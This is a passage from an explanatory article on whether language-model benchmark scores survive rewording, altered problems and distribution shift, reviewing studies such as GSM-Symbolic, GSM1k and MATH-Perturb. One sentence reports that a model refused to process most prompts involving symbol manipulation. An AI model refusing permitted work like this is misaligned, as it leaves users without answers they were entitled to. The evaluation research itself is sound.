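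Lunardi and colleagues checked their paraphrases only indirectly. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, so the paraphrases were about equally hard. They may still differ in meaning from the originals, since GPT-4o mini could have introduced errors at the same rate in all five. The researchers plan to check them by hand.

### Three measures over several wordings

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) filtered their rewordings more carefully. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings, with hints such as reordering the clauses or using a polite tone. They discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or that GPT-4.1-mini judged to differ in meaning. A second program checked that the original and the rewording implied each other. Five people then compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic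 verdicts on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The 13 models in the main comparison answered without random sampling.

Suppose question i has k wordings and the model answers c of them correctly. The study's three main measures are then:

- Strict accuracy, the share of questions with c = k, which is the worst-case accuracy W from earlier.
- Average accuracy, the mean of c/k over all questions.
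- Any-wording accuracy, the share of questions with c ≥ 1, which the model gets right in at least one wording.

An invented example shows how average accuracy can hide instability. The shop puts three questions to two models, each in four wordings.

| Question | Model D, wordings 1 to 4 | Model E, wordings 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a cracked kettle qualify for a refund? | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| Can a customer return opened software? | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
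| Who pays the return postage? | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ |

Both models give 8 right answers out of 12, an average accuracy of 67%. Both also get two of the three questions right in each wording, so a tester who switched from wording 1 to wording 2 would see no change in either score. But strict accuracy is 67% for Model D and 0% for Model E, and any-wording accuracy is 67% for D and 100% for E. The shop could fix Model D by teaching it one rule about postage, while Model E's errors could turn up on any question.

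Faghih and colleagues found a milder version of Model E's pattern. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the newest models they tested. SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, and TruthfulQA has questions on which many people hold false beliefs.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
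| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.8 | 87.6 |

On SimpleQA, rewording the questions lowered GPT-4.1's score by less than one point on average. But the model failed at least one rewording of about a third of the questions it had first answered correctly. These losses don't show in the average because gains offset them. Judged by its most common result across the rewordings of each question, GPT-4.1 went from right to not right on about 45 of its 1,040 questions, and from not right to right on about 46. The gains are also evidence against the idea that the model is sensitive to paraphrase because it memorised the benchmark's exact text. If it had, rewording should mostly have led to losses.

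Most of GPT-4.1's right answers nevertheless stayed right when the wording changed. If its errors on TruthfulQA had fallen at random, it would have got only 0.737⁴, or 30%, of the questions right in every one of even four wordings. Strict accuracy cannot rise as testers add wordings, so comparing two studies is fair only if both used about the same number. The two Qwen rows are also not perfectly comparable, because the first covers 388 questions and the second covers 275.

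Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as a sign of knowledge that the model has but retrieves unreliably. They argue that a model is unlikely to guess correctly when it must write out the answer rather than pick an option. To recover this knowledge, they told models to reword each question before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, much less than the 11-point gap between its original and any-wording scores. Qwen3 8B went from 2.7% to 4.0% correct, but its wrong answers rose from 48% to 76% because it declined to answer far less often.

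### How much of the sensitivity is an error of measurement?

Some of the instability comes from the tests themselves. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions, but acknowledges that some rewordings added or left out information and that the rigid answer format seems to have caused some of the errors.

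In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from bad marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, keeping the questions the same but using 12 templates, which are the instructions and layout around a question. For example, one template labels the options A to D, and another numbers them.

Common marking methods compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, or look for the expected words in its reply. One word-matching rule gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates when the researchers compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard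 deviation fell to half a point. For the four openly available models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Good marking doesn't require a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a conventional program that recognised equivalent expressions also gave stable rankings. So when a model's score drops sharply under a new prompt format, the only cause may be that the marking program failed to recognise its answers.

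Even with better marking, changing the wording sometimes changes whether a model's answer is correct. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had three people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness varied across the templates for 27% of the questions, ranging from 12% on SimpleQA to 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because one marking error among a question's 12 answers is enough to make correctness appear to vary. If people mismarked 1% of answers independently, this would happen for 11% of the questions whose correctness did not vary.

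Hua and colleagues regard the 73% as evidence that templates have little effect, while Faghih and colleagues present similar figures as a serious failure of reliability. They disagree largely about whether average accuracy or consistency on individual questions matters more. Under better marking, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by about half a point between templates, yet its correctness changed on 14% of the questions that people marked. Someone comparing models can rely on the steady average, but a customer with one question can't, because whether the answer is right may depend on the template.

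Hua and colleagues changed only the template, so the objection about marking doesn't settle how models respond to a reworded question either. When the question itself is reworded, the greater risk is that its meaning changes. If 3% of rewordings change the meaning and each question has eight rewordings, about 22% of questions will have at least one faulty version. This especially affects strict accuracy, because one faulty version can make the whole question count as wrong.

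On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues tested the effect of faulty rewordings by requiring a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each rewording as well. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's most common result differed from its original result fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For GPT-4.1-mini it fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, but for Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, only from 13.7% to 13.1%. On this benchmark, faulty rewordings may account for a third to a half of the instability measured in the steadiest models, but very little of it in a weak one.

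### A test in which the meaning can't drift

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) avoided both problems by having a program write the paraphrases. The program puts people in a line and describes it one pair of neighbours at a time, as in "Amy is in front of Bob". The model must say whether a person at one end is in front of the person at the other. For the second version, the program rewrites some statements in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them. The two versions are logically equivalent, and yes-or-no answers are easy to mark.

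GPT-5-mini scored about the same on the original versions (70% right) as on the rewritten ones (72%), but for 33% of the problems it got exactly one of the two versions right. It got both right for 55% and both wrong for 13%.

Chance could explain some of these changes, because the models ran at their default settings, which allow random choice, but it is a poor explanation for the drops in average accuracy. Shuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, whereas turning all of them round lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9 points and GPT-5's by a further 11. Changing the vocabulary had an even larger effect. When the program replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93% to 71%. It answered yes to 78% of the questions, although yes was correct for only half.

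These problems are more artificial than a customer's email, and some are very large. GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly 97% of the time with four people in the line, and 57% of the time with 1,024. Rewording causes the most errors near the limit of what a model can do, which fits the finding by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that models answer consistently on tasks they have mastered.

### Stronger models and longer reasoning

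Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, which usually makes their answers more consistent when the wording changes. In Jiang and Zhai's test, GPT-5.4 without reasoning was either right on both versions or wrong on both for 79% of the problems with up to 1,024 people. At its high reasoning setting, the figure was 99.4%, and nearly all of those answers were right. But on a separate set of problems with 2,048 people, the model at that setting got 94% of the original versions right and only 65% of the rewritten ones. That set also presented the problems differently, so length may not be the only cause of the gap.

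Reasoning doesn't make every model less sensitive to rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that read images and score a robot's performance against a written instruction. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to rewording of the instruction but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

Strong models also differ in how much rewording lowers their scores. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword multiple-choice questions in three ways and recorded the drop under the most damaging one. Averaged over six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, lost 5.7. Typos, odd spacing and other damage to words lowered scores more, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. The researchers suggest that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to answer than ordinary text because they standardise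 the language. They ran each prompt only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation.

Rewordings designed to cause errors do more damage than other rewordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a program to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make a small model answer wrongly. The paraphrases also caused errors in much larger models, including GPT-5. Stronger models generally failed less often on a single paraphrase but still failed on the worst of several.

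### What a steady answer is evidence of

A high strict score shows that a model's success did not depend on the exact text of one prompt. This evidence covers only wordings like those in the test. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities in decisions, checked 285 rewordings, accepted 262 and ran each of those four times. It found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models, but notes that this does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

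A model can be consistent across rewordings without being accurate. In experiments by Faghih and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got the same result across all wordings of 96% of the SimpleQA questions, one of the highest rates in the study. It was right on 0.9% of them and declined to answer nearly all the rest. Lunardi and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger ones (0.79).

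Even a model that answers every rewording correctly may have memorized the answer. If its training data contained a semantic duplicate of the question, another rewording may not stop it from recalling the answer. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training Olmo 3 on rewritten murder mysteries raised its score on the originals. Rewording can also fail to expose a shortcut, since the photograph rule gives the same decision however the customer phrases the request. Because rewording doesn't change the problem, it can't show whether the model would still answer correctly after a change that alters the correct answer.

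Consistency across wordings matters more to the shop when customers can reword an invalid claim and try again. If each customer writes only once, average accuracy determines how many mistakes the model makes. Suppose the model wrongly pays 5% of invalid claims, averaged over all wordings. If it pays the same 5% of claims whatever the wording, trying again doesn't help. If instead every invalid claim has a 5% chance of being paid with each new wording, a customer who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting paid. The average is the same in both cases, so the shop has to test several wordings of each claim to find out which model it has.

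## Do answers stay right when the problem itself is altered?

Testers can change a problem so that a memorised answer is wrong and the model has to work out a new one. They can also keep the answer the same and add a lure, a detail that could lead the model to take a wrong step. The table shows an invented school problem with four alterations.

| Version | Problem | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
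|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A shop sells 12 kettles on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many does it sell in all? | 36 | |
| New numbers | The same, with 15 kettles on Monday | 45 | 36, from memory |
| Irrelevant fact | The original, plus "Five of Tuesday's kettles were red" | 36 | 31, after subtracting the red ones |
| Reversal | The shop sells 36 kettles over the two days, twice as many on Tuesday as on Monday. How many does it sell on Monday? | 12 | 108, by the original method |
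| New rule | Work out 12 + 12 × 2, but add before you multiply | 48 | 36, by the usual rule |

Tests that alter the problem itself are more demanding than paraphrase tests, but their results are harder to interpret because an altered problem may be more difficult than the original. If a model's score falls, testers have to find out whether the model had relied on memory or whether the new problem would have lowered anyone's score.

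### Templates made from school problems

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. A program filled the blanks in 50 different ways, producing 50 tests of 100 questions each. The researchers gave these tests to 25 models, most of them small and openly available, and showed each model eight solved examples before every question.

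Scores varied from one test to the next, although every test required the same reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of that model's spread of scores, as it would be if the models had seen those questions in training.

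Other versions add two clauses that the solver has to use, or one clause that looks relevant but isn't. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
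| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Irrelevant clauses lowered scores the most. In one question, five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and o1-mini subtracted them from the total. Another question was about what a customer should pay now and included the fact that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

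### How far apart must two scores be?

A model that scores 90% on 100 questions could easily have scored 86% or 94% on another 100 questions of the same kind. If the model gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, the standard error of its score on n questions (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 3 percentage points.

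Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, examined whether chance could explain the drops in accuracy reported in GSM-Symbolic. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, fell from 88.0% on the original questions to 82.1% on the altered ones. The standard error of the first figure is 3.2 points, so chance could explain that drop. When they tested each of the 25 models separately, only three did significantly worse on the altered questions, and one did significantly better.

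Two of those four differences, Gemma-7b's drop and Llama3-8b's gain, may come from copying errors. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' published results, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same score on the altered questions, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation, although they were 17 points apart on the originals. Llama3-8b and its tuned version also share a score.

The spread between the 50 tests isn't surprising either. For a model with 79% accuracy, like Gemma2-9B, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points between tests of 100 questions. The observed standard deviation was 3.0 points, probably because some questions are easy in every version and others are hard in every version, so scores vary less by chance. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 13 points apart.

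In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get it right every time, even if the names in it change. Gemma2-9B sometimes failed a renamed version of a question it had answered correctly. That is a fair point about consistency, and it matches the results of paraphrase tests, but it isn't evidence that average accuracy fell or that memorization was the cause.

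The critics did find weak evidence of a general decline when they compared small groups of models together. Their second explanation for it is that the altered questions contain larger numbers. One original question involves 62 toys, while its template allows only totals from 100 to 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the sums correctly 82.1% of the time on that template, compared with 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. For Llama3-8B, the difference was less than one percentage point.

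Mirzadeh and colleagues checked for arithmetic errors and thought them too rare to matter. In Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. But small differences add up over a solution. If each question takes four calculations and errors are independent, the share of solutions without an arithmetic error falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would explain only 2.3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop.

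Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models using a method that accounts for similarity between versions of the same question. Eight models showed a significant drop, before any correction for testing 20 models at once. Four of those drops were no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the larger numbers. When the eight models wrote short programs to do the calculations, large numbers no longer made a significant difference. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation other than the repetition of learned patterns.

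With only 100 original questions, a true drop of three points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The new analysis also leaves out OpenAI's models and all models with 30 billion parameters or more. It weakens the claim that language models in general were reciting, but some of the small models probably did rely on familiar patterns.

### When is an added fact irrelevant?

Sampling error can't explain the lower scores on questions with irrelevant clauses added. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on these questions than on the originals. A more serious objection is that some of the added facts may have been relevant.

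*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new version of the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 altered questions, and 945 were usable. With these clauses, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant and accepted only 117. On those questions, accuracy was at most 2 points lower with the clause than without it, and no difference was statistically significant.

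In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. A solver could sensibly adjust the player's total for this. One accepted clause offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more, but the customer was buying fewer.

The filter may also have made the test easier. If GPT-5.5 recognised as irrelevant only the clauses that any strong model would ignore, it removed the most distracting clauses along with the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted more of them, about 36%, which shows how little the two judges agreed. The drops weren't significant on that larger set either, but Claude Opus 4.6 had written the clauses and was one of the models tested. The set of 117 is also small. At 95% accuracy its standard error is 2 points, so the experiment could have missed a drop of three or four points, but not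 one of 30.

Some of the errors in the original study were on problems that weren't ambiguous. For example, a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi, and last year's prices don't change what a customer owes today. The three models in the 2026 rerun seem to handle clear cases like these well. That matters to the shop because its customers often mention that the kettle was a gift or that a neighbour has the same one.

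### A fresh test written to match the old one

GSM8K had been public since 2021, so models might have trained on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore hired people to write new problems of the same kind without help from any language model. They called the new set GSM1k.

The two tests can be compared fairly only if they are equally hard. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and aimed for a set number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers differed. From the rest, they selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. Critics later found that GSM-Symbolic's answers were not matched to GSM8K's in this way.

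Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two language models that predated GSM8K did about equally well on both.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. With more than 1,200 problems in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points at 90% accuracy, so chance can't explain an 8-point gap.

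Memorization of the test explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to show larger drops, but only modestly so. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it on similar problems or on hints about the right reasoning steps. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, though their training data included a few GSM8K problems.

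The size of a drop also depends on how many problems a model can solve without having memorized the answers. Suppose a model has memorized a share m of the old test and solves any other problem with probability q. Its score is then m + (1 − m)q on the old test and q on the new one. A model that scores 90% on the old test and 82% on the new one would have memorized 44% of the old test. But if a model could solve 95% of the problems without memorization, memorizing the same 44% would raise its score only to 97%. A strong model may therefore have seen the old test even if its score barely drops on the new one, because memorization would have added little to its old score.

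This is good evidence for trusting such scores, within limits. In 2024, a leading model's GSM8K score would have closely predicted its accuracy on problems that nobody had yet written. Even models that had overfitted, or adapted too closely to the old test, could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right. However, the researchers had worked hard to make the new problems indistinguishable from the old ones, so the result supports predictions only for new problems of a familiar kind.

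### Alterations that break the old method

Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the method of solution unchanged. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a small edit makes the old method fail. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each of 279 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset. The simple version changed the answer but kept the method, while the hard version required a different and more difficult method.

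In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random to give a presentation. The chance that the three sit side by side is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and each must sit next to the person who speaks immediately before or after them. The second speaker must therefore sit in the middle, so the chance falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and gave the old answer.

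OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple alterations and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. All 18 models did worse on the hard versions.

Some of each drop may come from memorisation, and some from the hard versions being harder mathematics. To separate these effects, the researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems where it had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of the errors to memorised methods or assumptions that no longer applied, though the small sample makes that figure rough. A better control would be a set of problems that are as difficult as the hard versions but don't resemble any well-known problem. If models did better on that set, it would show that the familiar appearance of the hard versions had misled them.

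The gap between the simple and hard versions has narrowed in at least one newer model. On 115 of the altered pairs, o1-mini had scored 97% on the simple versions and 77% on the hard ones. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) tested six models on the same pairs, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 94% and 84%. All six models still did worse on the hard versions.

### Stress tests of models tuned by reinforcement learning

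Many recent gains in mathematics come from reinforcement learning. In the usual form, a model writes several answers to each question, a program checks the final results, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* what a held-out score shows about a model trained this way.

They tuned two models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, on the training questions of four benchmarks. They also tuned copies directly on the test questions, which would normally be cheating. Their measure of the benefit is the Oracle Performance Gap:

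gap = (test accuracy after training on the test − test accuracy after training on the training questions) ÷ test accuracy after training on the test.

The gap almost disappeared. On MATH, the 7B model scored 74.8% after training on the training questions and 74.4% after training on the test itself, a gap of −0.5%. Across both models and all four benchmarks, the gap ranged from −5.1% to 1.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing a model on unseen questions is no longer enough to measure generalisation.

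A small gap can also be good news, because developers hope that practice on one set of problems will help just as much on another, and here it did. The result does show that the training and test questions were interchangeable as practice material, so the test measured performance on new items from a familiar source.

The paper contrasts this with ordinary fine-tuning, where the gap was large, but the fine-tuned model is a poor baseline for judging reinforcement learning. The 7B model scored 68.8% on MATH before any tuning and only 23.6% after fine-tuning on questions paired with only final answers, probably because it had stopped writing out its reasoning.

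Three stress tests followed. In the complexity test, the researchers divided MATH into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The five 7B copies had nearly equal average scores, between 78.6% and 80.1%. When the researchers averaged only the four levels each copy had not trained on, the copies trained on harder problems scored higher. They took this as evidence that training on hard problems transfers best.

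But the calculation favours copies trained on harder levels, whether or not their training transfers, because it leaves out each copy's score on its own level. Suppose every copy scored 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 55% on the five levels. The copy trained on the easiest level would average 74% on the other four, and the copy trained on the hardest would average 84%, even though their scores were identical on every level. A sounder finding is that the harder the level, the further copies trained on other levels fell behind the copy trained on it. But that copy had an advantage, because the researchers tested it on the same problems they had trained it on.

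In the distribution test, Chen and colleagues used an embedding model to arrange about 45,000 mathematics problems by similarity. They trained a model on 2,000 problems from one small region and tested it on five sets at increasing distances. Training raised accuracy on the nearest set from 28.8% to 46.3%. On the other four, the change ranged from a gain of 0.75 points to a loss of 2.5. The researchers cite the losses on the two most distant sets as evidence that narrow training can do harm. But each set had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, and the standard error of each score is over 5 points. The test supports the more modest conclusion that the gain was largely confined to problems like those in training.

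The counterfactual test replaced a true mathematical rule with a false one stated in the problem. For example, a problem might tell the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the stated rule. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one example the researchers examined, the model used the standard order of operations instead of the stated one.

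The researchers' conclusion that the models recite rules instead of reasoning from them is too strong, since the 7B model followed the false rule in 41% of cases. An unfamiliar rule can also make a calculation longer or more awkward. Because the researchers report no counterfactual scores for the models before tuning, the results can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness. Still, a drop of more than 30 points is far too large to be sampling error. The shop would face the same problem if it shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 and put the new policy in the prompt. A model trained on years of old decisions might still allow 30 days.

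### Which drops remain in current models?

For the strongest models, the conclusion that language models often recite procedures is out of date in school mathematics. Changing the numbers in a problem had almost no effect on GPT-4o even in 2024, and adding clearly irrelevant facts had little effect on the models in the 2026 rerun. Researchers still cite the older results as if they described language models in general. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) repeats the 65% drop from GSM-Symbolic and draws this conclusion from several such tests.

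Strong models also answer accurately despite some kinds of flaws in the reasoning they are given. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions with steps missing or unnecessary steps added, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 98% or 99% accuracy.

Less familiar alterations still reduce accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) kept difficult contest problems the same but scrambled their text, for instance by laying it out along a back-and-forth path. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two open models. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. On one set of problems, Gemini scored 99% when the path ran horizontally but 65% when it ran vertically. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, largely because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. These refusals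 are weak evidence about its mathematical ability, but they would still leave a user without an answer.

The largest remaining failure in these studies is on problems that have no answer. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested open models on altered school problems in Bangla. The best models got more than 85% right when the numbers changed or the problem was reversed. On an alteration called "critical thinking", which in the English version of the test removes a fact that the solver needs, accuracy ranged from 6.6% for Qwen3-32B to 31.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which may do better. The shop would face the same problem if a customer emailed without saying when they bought the kettle. The model should ask for the date, but a high score on problems that all have answers is no evidence that it will do so.

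## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

A developer usually has plenty of in-distribution data and little from the places where it will use the model next. The shop can test its model on thousands of old British emails, but it may have no labelled emails from the country it is about to enter. If accuracy on the old emails predicted accuracy on the new ones, the shop could choose a model without waiting for complaints.

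The leading models did nearly as well on GSM1k, a newly written set of school mathematics problems, as on GSM8K, which is some evidence that accuracy carries over to unfamiliar problems. Researchers have studied the question most thoroughly in image classifiers, because they can train thousands of them on known data and test them all on data from another source.

### A guarantee that allows almost anything

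Theory does give a guarantee. Let D be the distribution of the familiar data and D′ that of the unfamiliar data. For any model f,

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where acc is accuracy and d is a distance between the two distributions. A common choice for d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any single event. "The model answers correctly" is one such event, so its probability can't differ by more than d.

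The bound is useful when the distance d is tiny. If 2% of next year's emails come from a new source and the rest from the old one, d is at most 0.02, and accuracy can change by at most 2 percentage points. But d also counts differences that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose every email from the new customers quotes prices in euros and no email from the British customers does. The probability that an email quotes prices in euros is then 1 in the new inbox and 0 in the British one, so d equals 1, and the bound permits any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

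More refined bounds count only the differences that a given class of models could detect. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that even these bounds can tightly constrain accuracy on unfamiliar data only where it has to be close to accuracy on familiar data. They can't describe cases where accuracy falls by a large but predictable amount.

### A line through thousands of models

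Miller and colleagues found many such cases. They trained more than 3,000 models and followed the same three steps for each pair of familiar and unfamiliar datasets:

1. Train many models independently on data from the familiar source, varying the type of model, the amount of data and the training settings.
2. Test every model on held-out familiar data and on the unfamiliar data.
3. Plot each model as a point, with familiar accuracy on one axis and unfamiliar accuracy on the other.

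They also stretched both axes with the probit function, written Φ⁻¹. The probit of an accuracy is the value below which that share of a standard bell curve lies. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. Going from 84% to 97.7% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. On these axes the points often lay very close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + intercept.

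One test compared models' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with their accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set built by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Across 219 models, a line fitted the relationship between the two accuracies almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Another test used models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013. Their unfamiliar score was their accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region of the world where they did worst, and R² was 0.984. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same lines as modern neural networks. More training data or longer training only moved a model along the line.

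An invented line with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5 shows what such a fit predicts.

| Familiar accuracy | Its probit | 0.9 × probit − 0.5 | Unfamiliar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.98 | 84% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.59 | 94% |

Every model does worse on the unfamiliar data, but the losses follow a regular pattern. Someone who knew the pattern would expect the 95% model to beat the 90% model by about ten points on unfamiliar data. Accuracy on familiar data is still a poor guide to the number of mistakes a model will make on unfamiliar data, and it becomes a worse guide as models improve. The 80% model makes twice as many errors on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, while the 99% model makes more than five times as many.

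The shop can't know the line in advance, because the slope and intercept come from testing models on the unfamiliar data. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a line where similar shifts have produced one. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracies fell along lines on several other image collections. But the slope and intercept can differ from shift to shift. The shop could use lines from other shifts alone to infer which of its models will probably do better in the new country, but not how well any of them will do. Unmarked emails from that country could help it estimate how well they will do, because researchers can often estimate neural networks' accuracy on unfamiliar data from how often the networks agree with one another, which they can measure without knowing the right answers.

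The line also depends on how models are trained. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a model from the 95% row starts guessing at random on half the questions. Its accuracy drops to about 73% on familiar data and 67% on unfamiliar data, which is above the 52% that the line predicts for a model scoring 73% on familiar data. Researchers often treat distance above the line as a sign of robustness, so by that measure the guessing makes the model more robust. Miller and colleagues, who describe this example, limit their claim to models trained in the ordinary way on the familiar data. For those models, they conjecture that the line for a shift such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 predicts unfamiliar accuracy to within one percentage point.

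### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such lines could arise. The task has two answers, and the classifier multiplies each measurement in an input by a weight and adds up the results. When the noise in the data follows a bell curve, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(signal ÷ noise), so the probit of its accuracy is its signal-to-noise ratio.

Now suppose the shift multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, and also moves all the data slightly in a random direction. The new probit is the old one times α/γ, plus a term for the move. When the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the classifier's direction, so the extra term is close to zero. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is now the number of dimensions. All such classifiers then lie near one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a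 classifier that is 90% accurate on familiar data is about 82% accurate on unfamiliar data.

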